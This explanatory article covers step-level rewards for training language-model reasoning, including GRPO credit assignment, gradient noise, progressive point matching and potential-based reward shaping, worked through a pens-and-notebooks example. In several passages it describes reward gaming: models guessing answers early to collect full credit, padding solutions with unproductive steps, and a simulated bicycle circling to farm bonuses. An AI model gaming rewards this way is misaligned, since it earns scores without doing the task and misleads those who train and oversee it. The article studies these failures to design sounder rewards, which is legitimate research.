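# Step-level rewards for reasoning chains: how partial credit speeds learning and why it is hard to design

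## What a step-level reward is

A step-level reward is a score for one intermediate step in a language model's reasoning, such as a single equation in the solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual alternative is one score for the final answer. That score is easy to compute when a program can compare the answer with a known solution, but it does not show which steps in a long attempt were right or wrong. Step-level rewards provide that information, but they require someone to decide what counts as a good step.

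Researchers call the two options outcome supervision and process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines process supervision as showing the learner a reward at every step, and outcome supervision as showing only the total reward for the whole solution.

### A solution as a sequence of decisions

One small problem will serve as the example throughout. Pens cost 3 and notebooks cost 5. Seven items cost 27. How many are notebooks? With p for the number of pens and n for the number of notebooks, a solution runs:

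1. p + n = 7
2. 3p + 5n = 27
3. 21 + 2n = 27
4. n = 3

(The third line comes from replacing p with 7 − n in the second.) Written steps like these, produced before the final answer, form a reasoning chain.

Reinforcement learning developed around games and robots, where an agent observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to reasoning. The state is the question plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. The new state is the old one with that step added, so the transition involves no chance. The actions can also be individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model writes one at a time.

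What counts as one step is a convention. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that many methods split reasoning at sentences or blank lines, which can produce steps of very uneven size because models format their work differently. Some methods use another language model to split the reasoning.

Five terms recur from here on.

The **policy** is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns each possible next step a probability, π(a | s), where s is the state and a is the action. After the step p + n = 7, the policy might give probability 0.7 to the correct price equation, 3p + 5n = 27, and 0.1 to the version with the prices swapped, 5p + 3n = 27.

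The **reward** is a number r(s, a) for taking step a in state s. A step-level reward can be nonzero at any step, whereas an outcome reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The **value** of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward under the policy, written V(s) = E[R | s], where R is the sum of the rewards still to come and E averages over the ways the policy might continue. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, the value is the chance of getting the answer right from that state.

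The **advantage** of a step is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking step a from state s, and V(s) is the average expected reward over the steps the policy might take from that state. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 has an advantage of 0.2.

The **policy-gradient update** uses advantages to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers θ that training changes: Δθ ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient term is the direction of adjustment that makes step a more likely, and the advantage A(s, a) multiplies it to set the size and sign of the adjustment. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive multiplier makes the step more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

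### How GRPO spreads one reward over a whole solution

True advantages are unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate them. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the standard choice, trains a second model to predict the value at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objected that this second model is usually about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. The paper proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem (64 in that paper), scores each, and sets the advantage of solution i to

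Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards in the group and std its standard deviation. Every token of solution i then gets this same Aᵢ. If all solutions in the group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

Suppose the group for the pens problem has four solutions. Two are right, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Solution | What it contains | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
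|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The four correct lines | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| B | The first three correct lines, then 2n = 6 misread as n = 6 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| C | p + n = 7, then the prices swapped | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| D | A lucky guess | 3 | 1 | +1 |

The opening line p + n = 7 occurs in A, B and C. Ignoring GRPO's length averaging, it receives +1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so this update makes a correct opening less likely. The price equation 3p + 5n = 27 gets +1 from A and −1 from B, which cancel. The lucky guess gets the full +1. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives a similar two-step arithmetic example, in which a correct intermediate result of 20 loses probability because the final answer was wrong.

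Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove in general that when the reward comes only at the end, GRPO can assign different credit to different solutions but gives every token within a solution the same advantage. This happens because GRPO combines an outcome reward with a single baseline for the whole solution, though they attribute it to the reward alone. PPO can train on the same outcome reward and still give different tokens different advantages, because its value model estimates the chance of success at each point.

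GRPO can still learn which steps are good. When several solutions in a group begin with the same words, the shared opening gets a push from each, and the sum reflects how often that opening led to a right answer. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) uses this overlap to argue that the algorithm contains a hidden, though defective, step-scoring model. Over enough samples, the average push on a step becomes proportional to its real advantage. In the group above, the step p + n = 7 had bad luck, with one success in three against one in two for the group. Such noise grows with the number of tokens that share one number. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result), puts a typical chain at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2025 competition.

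GRPO can give a correct step a negative advantage. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a GRPO-trained policy to sample solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. An external language model split each solution into steps and judged every step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In the failed solutions, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and GRPO would have given all of them a negative advantage. In the successful ones, 6.6% of the steps were wrong and would have received a positive advantage. These figures depend on the judge, and the first probably overstates the harm, since a correct step in a failed solution may well occur in successful solutions too. Correctness is also hard to define, because a step can follow validly from an earlier mistake and still be worthless. For this reason, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) marks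 only the position of the first error.

### What each reward reveals about a slip

The first three lines of Solution B are correct and the last is wrong. Its outcome reward is 0, which indicates a mistake somewhere in the four lines. Its step rewards for correctness are 1, 1, 1, 0, which show that the mistake is in the last line. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, explains that for a wrong solution both kinds of feedback reveal that a mistake exists, but only step feedback shows where it is.

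They treat the two as equally informative for a right solution, assuming every step is then correct. Solution D is the exception, because its guess earns the full outcome reward but a grader who reads the steps would find no reasoning to credit. Right answers without sound reasoning are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark, ProcessBench, in which 51.8% of right answers to olympiad-level questions rested on a flawed chain.

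Better information does not automatically mean better credit, however. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for step rewards. It normalises all the step scores in a group together, then sets the advantage of each token to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Take a group of only A and B, with 1 for each correct step and 0 for the slip. The advantages, line by line, come out as follows:

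| Solution | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.51 | +1.13 | +0.76 | +0.38 |
| B | −1.51 | −1.89 | −2.27 | −2.65 |

The slip now gets the largest penalty, which uniform credit could not achieve. But the three correct lines of B are still negative, because each line's total includes the scores of the lines after it. Whether a step reward avoids penalizing correct steps in a failed solution therefore depends on both the scores and how the algorithm adds them up.

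### Dense, shaped and process rewards

"Dense", "shaped" and "process" rewards are different things, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. A dense reward arrives at many steps, while a sparse reward arrives at few or only at the end. A shaped reward includes an extra term to guide learning, R′ = R + F, where R is the reward for the actual goal and F is the addition. In one well-known form, F rewards changes in a *potential*, a number for how promising each partial solution is. A process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning itself.

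Shaped, dense and process rewards are easy to confuse because shaping is commonly used to make sparse rewards dense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives the formula above, calls this the primary objective of shaping. But a reward can have one of these properties without having all three. In the PPO setup that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each token carries a small penalty if the model drifts from its starting version. This penalty is dense and is added to the main reward, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. A single mark at the end of the pens problem for "every line follows from the ones before" is a process reward, but it is sparse. If an examiner awards one mark per correct line, and those marks are the goal, the reward is dense and concerns the process, but it isn't shaped because it isn't added to some other goal.

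The word "dense" also causes confusion. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that training carries the final reward back to every earlier position, and calls the resulting signal dense. By that measure, GRPO with an outcome reward is dense too, since every token of B gets a number, even though it is the same number for each token. From here on, "dense" describes the rewards themselves, not the advantages that an algorithm computes from them.

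### Correct steps and steps that make progress

A grader can judge a step by whether it is correct or by whether it brings the solution closer to the right answer. Suppose solution B begins by restating the question, and the policy solves the problem half the time (an invented figure) when given only the question.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
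| "There are seven items, some pens and some notebooks." | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| p + n = 7 | Yes | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 3p + 5n = 27 | Yes | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 21 + 2n = 27 | Yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| n = 6 | No | 0 | −0.90 |

The restatement is correct but makes no progress, so a reward for correctness gives it as much as the price equation, while a reward for progress gives it zero. The change in the last column is the advantage from the list of terms above, and Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure it.

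Graders who work from written instructions have run into the same problem, and the instructions usually add a third label to handle it. Lightman and colleagues told their human labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct and easy to check, and positive only if it also moved towards the solution. In an early phase of that project, labellers built solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) uses the same three classes. *VersaPRM* (2025) separates a "GOOD" step from an "OK" one, such as a step that repeats earlier information. *PRISM* (2026) instructs its automatic grader to give 0 instead of +1 to a correct step that does not advance the solution.

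A correct step can make the solution harder to reach. Dividing the price equation by 7 is valid, but it leaves the model with fractions, which make errors more likely. A model can also make mistakes and still get the right answer. If it writes 21 + 2n = 29 and then 2n = 6, the two errors cancel and it arrives at n = 3. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, which is one reason they don't grade steps on correctness. Whether to encourage such steps depends on what the reasoning is for. If people will read it and rely on it, a wrong line is a defect even if it helped the model reach the answer.

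Progress is the less settled of the two notions. Lee and Hockenmaier find two definitions in the literature: a step makes progress if it lies on a known correct solution path, or if it leaves a high chance of reaching the right answer. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) proposes a third, which gives a step more credit when later steps use its result. The chance of reaching the right answer also depends on the solver. If a solver never fails on problems like this one, its chance is 1 before and after the price equation, so the equation makes no measurable progress.

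It is also easy to confuse the chance of a correct final answer with the change a step makes to that chance. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) scores a step by the probability that the final answer will be right, given everything up to that point. On that scale, the restatement would score 0.80 if it came after the price equation instead of at the start, but only because of the equations before it. A trained model that scores each step is called a "process reward model", whether it estimates this probability or learns from human judgements of correctness. Two process reward models can therefore give the same line different scores without either being wrong.

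## Why partial credit speeds up learning

With an outcome reward, a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, and its success rate falls quickly as problems get longer. Suppose each step is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The model then solves an n-step problem with probability 0.8ⁿ.

| Steps | Success rate | Groups of 8 attempts that all fail |
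|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 99.99% |

The model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt fails. Only about one group in 11 leads to an update at 20 steps, and about one in 8,800 at 50 steps. Increasing the group size to 64 attempts still leaves 48% of groups with no successful attempt at 20 steps, and 99.9% at 50.

Partial credit removes nearly all of these ties. If each attempt at the 20-step problem earns one point for every step it completes before its first mistake, the average score is about four, and all eight attempts in a group get the same score only about three times in a million. Almost every group then contains better and worse attempts to compare, even though almost none reach the answer.

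Groups without a usable comparison are common in real training too. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 logged groups, each with four attempts at a grade-school problem, produced no update. That count includes groups in which every attempt succeeded, since they offer no comparison either. On harder material, *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 34% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%. (A notice on the preprint warns that its results may change while the authors investigate an issue.) *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone". On its hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems in 16 tries.

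It is harder to establish how much all-fail groups hold a model back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and model performance, but a weaker model fails more often regardless of why it is weak.

### Signal and noise in the gradient

A group with one success leads to an update, though not necessarily a good one. The gradient is the direction of adjustment that would raise the expected reward fastest. Training estimates it from a handful of sampled attempts, so the estimate varies with the attempts drawn. The estimate's signal-to-noise ratio is the size of its average divided by its typical spread around that average.

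This ratio falls when success is rare. Without the group average that GRPO subtracts, an attempt with reward 0 contributes nothing to the estimate, and one with reward 1 contributes some amount v. If a fraction ε of attempts succeed, the contribution has mean εv and standard deviation v√(ε(1 − ε)), so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is about √ε when ε is small. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a general version, in which √ε is the upper limit for any reward that only successful attempts can earn.

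If a problem takes n steps and each succeeds with probability p, then ε is pⁿ and the ratio is about p^(n/2). For p = 0.8, the ratio is 0.11 at 20 steps and 0.004 at 50. Averaging over M attempts multiplies the ratio by √M, so raising it to 1 takes about 1/ε attempts, which is 87 for the 20-step problem and 70,000 for the 50-step one.

The ratio limits how fast a model can safely learn. For a smooth objective J and an update of standard size, Zhang, Mei and colleagues use the bound

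expected improvement ≥ ½ ‖∇J‖² (1 − 1/SNR²),

where ∇J is the true gradient and SNR the signal-to-noise ratio. Below a ratio of 1 the right-hand side is negative, so the bound no longer guarantees that an average update helps. Smaller updates restore the guarantee, but learning then takes longer.

Noise can also make training unstable. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) explains that when successes are rare, the gradient estimate is almost always zero, with an occasional large spike. GRPO enlarges these spikes when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One success among 8 attempts gets an advantage of 2.6, and one among 64 gets 7.9. The damage from a bad update can then compound, because the worsened model generates the next round of training data.

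Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trace the noise to two causes. A long solution adds up the randomness of many tokens, and a reward at the end multiplies every token's contribution by the same uncertain result. In their training runs, high gradient variance came before a sudden surge in gradient size, and then the model's scores collapsed. They kept the outcome reward and stabilised training by subtracting a better baseline for each token. These results support the link between noise and collapse, but also show that step rewards are not the only remedy.

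Dense feedback also does not guarantee a low-noise gradient estimate. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) studied simple control systems that receive a reward at every time step. The noise still grew relative to the signal as the policy approached the best one, sometimes enough to destabilise training.

### Progressive point matching

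Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, propose a way to give partial credit using one reference solution per problem. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the reference solution and lists its checkpoints, which are intermediate results such as a derived equation. The instructions ask for six to twelve, ending with the final answer.
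2. The language model also records which checkpoints depend on which others.
3. The policy writes its own attempt without seeing the reference. The training program cuts the attempt into segments, either at the turns of a dialogue or into four stretches of equal length.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the attempt from the beginning to the end of each segment and marks the checkpoints reached so far.
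5. Each segment earns a reward equal to the number of checkpoints it adds.
6. GRPO compares these rewards across the group, so different parts of one attempt can get different advantages.

If the four lines of the pens solution are checkpoints, Solution B earns 1, 1, 1 and 0, because its first three lines are correct and its last, n = 6, is wrong. Restating the question or repeating a derivation earns nothing.

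Counting checkpoints can reward a failed attempt more than a correct one that takes a different route. Someone might reason that seven pens would cost 21, so the remaining 6 must come from notebooks, which each cost 2 more than a pen, giving n = 3. This solution is correct but reaches only the last checkpoint. It would earn 1 while the failed Solution B earns 3, so training would favour Solution B.

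Fu and colleagues fix this by counting a skipped checkpoint as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. All the checkpoints lead to the final answer, so an attempt that gets the answer receives credit for all of them. The short solution now earns 4 and beats Solution B.

The rule also keeps the best policy the same as under the outcome reward. Let φ be the number of checkpoints reached so far. Each segment earns the increase in φ, so an attempt's total reward is the final value of φ. This total is at most n, the number of checkpoints, and equals n only if the attempt reaches the answer. If some policy can always reach the answer, the policies that always do are exactly those with the highest average reward, both under this rule and under the outcome reward.

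Partial credit can favour an approach that never reaches the answer. Suppose a model can choose between a safe approach that always reaches three of four checkpoints but never the answer, and a risky one that reaches the answer half the time and otherwise reaches no checkpoints. The safe approach averages 3 points and the risky one 2, so partial credit favours the safe approach, while the outcome reward favours the risky one. Potential-based shaping, an older scheme, avoids this conflict by taking back the partial credit when an attempt fails, whereas progressive point matching lets failed attempts keep it.

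The implementation also departs from the proof. The language model that records dependencies is instructed not to let a final answer cancel specific derivations. If it follows this instruction, a correct solution by another route can miss some credit, which the rule was meant to prevent. On most tasks, Fu and colleagues add the ordinary outcome reward to the partial credit, which should reduce the problem. Neither reward helps against lucky guesses, since a guess of n = 3 earns full marks under both.

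### How the advantage should grow with length

Fu and colleagues prove how the signal-to-noise ratio changes with the number of checkpoints n. They assume that the model reaches each checkpoint with the same probability p once it has reached the ones it depends on, and that these events are independent. They compare three rewards:

- **Outcome reward.** The ratio scales as p^(n/2), as in the calculation above.
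- **Partial credit spread over the whole solution.** Every token gets the same credit, based on the share of checkpoints reached. Under some conditions on how the checkpoints depend on each other, the ratio scales as n^(−1/2).
- **Partial credit per turn.** Each turn gets credit only for the checkpoint it reached. The ratio scales as E[C]/√Var(C), the average number of checkpoints reached divided by its standard deviation.

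With credit per turn, the ratio grows as √n if the checkpoints are independent sub-problems, but levels off at a constant if each checkpoint requires the one before it. Longer problems therefore give a clearer signal only in the first case. The table gives these expressions for p = 0.8 without constant factors, so only the trend along each row is meaningful.

| Reward | n = 4 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
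| Outcome | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| Partial credit, whole solution | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Partial credit per turn, chain | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Partial credit per turn, independent | 4.0 | 8.9 | 14 |

Most of the improvement comes from having partial credit at all, which turns an exponential decline into a slow one. Giving the credit turn by turn also reduces noise. If the whole solution shares one score, luck on the third sub-problem changes the update for the seventeenth, even when the two are unrelated.

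Credit per turn works least well when the task has a bottleneck, where many checkpoints depend on one that the model rarely reaches. An attempt then gets either almost no credit or a great deal, and the ratio can again fall as n^(−1/2).

A high ratio shows that the estimates agree with each other, but not that they point in the best direction. In the proof, each turn gets only its own reward, so an early step in a chain gets no credit for the later steps it makes possible. This loses no accuracy when the sub-problems are independent, but in a chain it reduces noise while making the estimated value of early steps somewhat less accurate.

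### Tests on synthetic problems

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks at opposite ends of this range. In Multi-Countdown, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solves n separate number puzzles, such as making 82 from 20, 32, 59 and 75. It receives the outcome reward only if all n answers are right. In Matrix Manipulation, a 4-billion-parameter model applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers, such as a rotation and then a reflection, and each operation acts on the result of the previous one. The model gets one puzzle or operation per turn and can use at most 512 tokens to solve it.

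Partial credit beat the outcome reward on both tasks, and its lead grew with n. The lead grew more slowly on Matrix Manipulation, as the theorem predicts for a chain. Both tasks suit the method unusually well because they are already divided into turns and each intermediate result is easy to check.

GSM-Infinite is closer to ordinary reasoning. It generates word problems from a network of quantities, where n is the number of operations between the given facts and the answer. The problems have no turns, so the training program split each attempt into four parts, and a language model judged the checkpoints. The table shows success rates after 400 million training tokens.

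| Training method | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Outcome reward | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Reward for correct steps | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Verifree | 0.828 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| Partial credit, whole solution | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Partial credit, segment level | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

On the easiest problems, segment-level credit did slightly worse than the outcome reward. The model already solved 13% of these problems before training, so most groups of 16 attempts would have contained a success. Verifree, which rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable, did best on them. Segment-level credit reached five times the outcome reward's success rate at n = 16 and twice its rate at n = 24, where credit spread over the whole solution gave no benefit. Rewarding each segment for logical correctness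 did worse than the outcome reward at every length, so it matters what the extra feedback measures as well as how much there is.

The result at n = 24 is sensitive to the training setup. Without the added outcome reward, success fell from 0.191 to 0.063, close to the starting model's level. Restoring GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation cut it to 0.071. Fu and colleagues list removing this division, and filtering out attempts cut off by the length limit, among their departures from standard GRPO. Some of the gap between partial credit and the outcome reward may therefore come from these settings. But they tuned the remaining settings for standard GRPO and reused them for the other methods, which favours the outcome reward.

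They also checked the judge by putting progressively longer openings of a reference solution into the prompt and letting a model continue from there. If the judge measures progress well, its scores should rise with the model's success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with their judging instructions and 0.768 with ordinary grading instructions.

A step-level reward can speed up learning per training token or per update without reducing the total computation needed. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scored steps by sampling continuations from them. Training with this reward beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but finished 14.3 points behind when both had generated the same number of tokens. Progressive point matching doesn't need these continuations, but it does need a reference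 solution for every problem and a judge to read every attempt several times.

### Competition problems

The gains were much smaller on ordinary competition mathematics. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from the Polaris collection, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt in training and about 16,000 in testing. On held-out Polaris problems, single-try accuracy was 0.459 with partial credit, 0.441 with GRPO on the outcome reward, and 0.461 with Verifree.

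| Test | Starting model | GRPO | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, one try | 0.510 | 0.560 | 0.535 |
| AIME25, best of eight | 0.740 | 0.727 | 0.748 |
| HMMT25, one try | 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.379 |
| HMMT25, best of eight | 0.569 | 0.556 | 0.598 |

AIME25 and HMMT25 are 2025 contests, and "best of eight" is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right. Partial credit scored higher than GRPO on three of the four measures, but lower on single-try accuracy on AIME25. Each contest set has only 30 problems, so a gap of 0.025 is less than one problem. These results do not establish that either method is better, but they fit the explanation above, since the starting model already solved many of the problems and GRPO had successes to learn from.

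### Problems the model almost never solves

Partial credit should matter most where the outcome reward is nearly always zero. To test this, Fu and colleagues took hard problems from *POPE* (2026), which trains models on such problems by showing them the start of a reference solution. They kept 382 problems that a model had failed in all 16 tries but could sometimes solve after reading the first ten paragraphs of a solution. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, at which its success rate was zero, and tested it with a limit of about 16,000.

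| Training method | One try | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Reward for correct steps | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| POPE | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| Partial credit without the full-credit rule | 0.021 | 0.093 |
| Partial credit | 0.035 | 0.148 |

GRPO learned nothing, because only about 0.2% of its attempts gave it anything to train on. With partial credit, about 95% of attempts did. The success rate rose almost ninefold, but more than 96% of single attempts still failed. The test also appears to use the training problems, so it measures whether the model can learn those problems and gives little evidence of whether it would do better on new ones.

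When checkpoints earned credit only in the order of the reference solution, the single-try gain disappeared and success fell to 0.0004. The full-credit rule helped in this run but made little difference in a second one with an 8,000-token limit, where single-try success was 0.039 with the rule and 0.041 without it. At 4,000 tokens, where the method was most useful, the model never reached an answer at the start of training, so the proof that partial credit leaves the best policy unchanged may not apply.

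*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. The starting model was right 3.9% of the time. Training on the final answer raised this to 10.2%, and training with credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. The experiment shows what nearly perfect partial credit can do, but the model was tested on the same problem it was trained on, and accurate credit is much easier to design for one known problem than for thousands.

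They also found limits to partial credit. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, partial credit taught it many of the intermediate results, but its success rate stayed at 0%. In a separate task, the model had to produce an exact sentence, and partial credit depended on how close its text came. This helped a model that rarely produced the sentence, but it worked less well than a pass/fail reward for a model that already produced it fairly often, probably because near misses earned almost as much as the exact text.

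Partial credit can get learning started and then hold it back. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects on programming puzzles in an invented language. The model had failed to solve these puzzles in 128 tries. Partial credit was the share of tests that a finished program passed, so it graded the result and not the steps. The model learned nothing from a pass/fail reward alone. With partial credit alone, it stopped improving after about 100 updates, when fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test. When the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to pass/fail, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates before rising abruptly to nearly 100%.

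A warm-up also made training faster and smoother on puzzles the model could already solve occasionally. It failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of passed tests rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never solved a puzzle completely.

### Early guessing under a length limit

Doubling the token limit in the second run on the POPE problems did not clearly produce a better model. When tested at 16,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored 0.039 on single tries and 0.125 on best of eight, compared with 0.035 and 0.148 for the model trained with 4,000. The 8,000-token model's solutions had become short because it tended to guess an answer early and stop.

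Fu and colleagues suggest that the length limit caused this. With 8,000 tokens, the model could sometimes finish a problem, so training favoured attempts that reached an answer before the limit. With 4,000, it could not finish, so it could earn more only by reaching more checkpoints. The full-credit rule may have made guessing more attractive, since a correct guess earns every checkpoint at once. Fu and colleagues expect the pressure to disappear when the limit is generous, as it was in the synthetic tasks, but all their training runs on competition problems used tighter limits.

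## Adding step rewards without changing the goal

An added reward can speed up learning and still teach the wrong behaviour. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, a program trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. The program received a bonus whenever the bicycle moved closer to the target but no penalty when it moved away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

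Suppose the bicycle earns a bonus of 1 for each metre it moves closer to the target and loses nothing for moving away. On each lap of a circle 10 metres across, it gets about 10 metres closer during one half and 10 metres farther away during the other, so a lap earns about 10. A hundred laps earn about 1,000, as much bonus as the whole ride to the target, and the bicycle can keep circling. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot football, where a bonus for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

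### Paying for changes in potential

The remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, is to charge for moving backwards at the same rate as the bonus for moving forwards. Each state s gets a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward with each step of delay. If γ = 1, delay does not shrink the reward, and F is the change in potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the target. The rider would then gain 10 on one side of the circle and lose 10 on the other, for a total of zero per lap.

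To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, take an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Let U be its total discounted reward without shaping. Shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every other potential between the two ends cancels in the same way, which mathematicians call telescoping. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the shaped total is

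U_Φ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the question, so it lowers the total reward of every attempt at that question by the same amount. If the final potential is zero, shaping doesn't change the totals in any other way, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same argument works from any state s partway through the chain. Shaping lowers the total reward of every continuation by Φ(s), so Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s) and the advantage doesn't change.

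This works even if the potentials are inaccurate. If a judge gives a high potential to a wrong equation, the attempt loses that credit before it ends. A bad potential can slow learning, but it can't give a wrong solution a higher total reward than a right one.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. Other additions can be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in each task. For example, progressive point matching preserves the best policies if some policy can always reach the answer.

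### The conditions

**The potential must be zero where an attempt ends.** Grześ gives an example in which the good ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad ending has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 just before the end, the good ending yields 110 and the bad one 1,000, so the learner prefers the bad one. Setting the final potential to zero solves this because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the attempt has built up. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because the states just before the two endings can differ in the same way.

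An ending is any state where the attempt stops, including when it hits a length limit. If the value assigned to an ending isn't zero, a language model could earn extra reward by running out of tokens at a promising point.

**The potential must depend only on the state.** For a reasoning chain, the state is the question and the text so far, so the potential can't depend on whether the final answer will turn out to be right.

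**The discount factor in F must match the one in training.** Otherwise the intermediate potentials don't cancel.

**If potentials change during training, each one must be counted consistently.** A judge or value model may improve over time, so the same state can have a different potential later. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proves that the guarantee still holds if the program computes a state's potential when the attempt reaches it and reuses that number when the attempt leaves. The paper demonstrates this with random potentials that never converged.

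Consistency also matters for a language-model judge, which may score the same partial solution 0.5 once and 0.6 the next time. If the program runs the judge twice on that solution, the 0.1 difference remains in the total.

### The pens problem with potentials

Let the potential in the pens problem be 0 for the question alone, 0.25 after the first correct line, 0.5 after the second, 0.75 after the third and 0 at the end. Let γ be 1 and the outcome reward be 1 for a right answer.

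The table compares three solutions. The direct one has the usual four lines. The padded one also restates the question at the start and repeats p + n = 7 as n + p = 7. Neither extra line makes progress, so neither changes the potential. The failed one ends with n = 6. The last column shows the rewards when shaping is replaced with a plain bonus of 0.25 for every correct line, on top of the outcome reward.

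| Solution | Shaped reward, line by line | Shaped total | Total with plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Padded | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Failed | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The shaped totals equal the outcome rewards. The plain bonus rewards padding without limit. Six more restatements would raise the failed solution's total to 2.25, more than the direct solution's total.

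### What is different about text

A reasoning chain can't return to an earlier state the way a bicycle can return to an earlier position, because each step adds text. Padding is the equivalent of riding in a loop, because it creates new states that are no closer to the answer.

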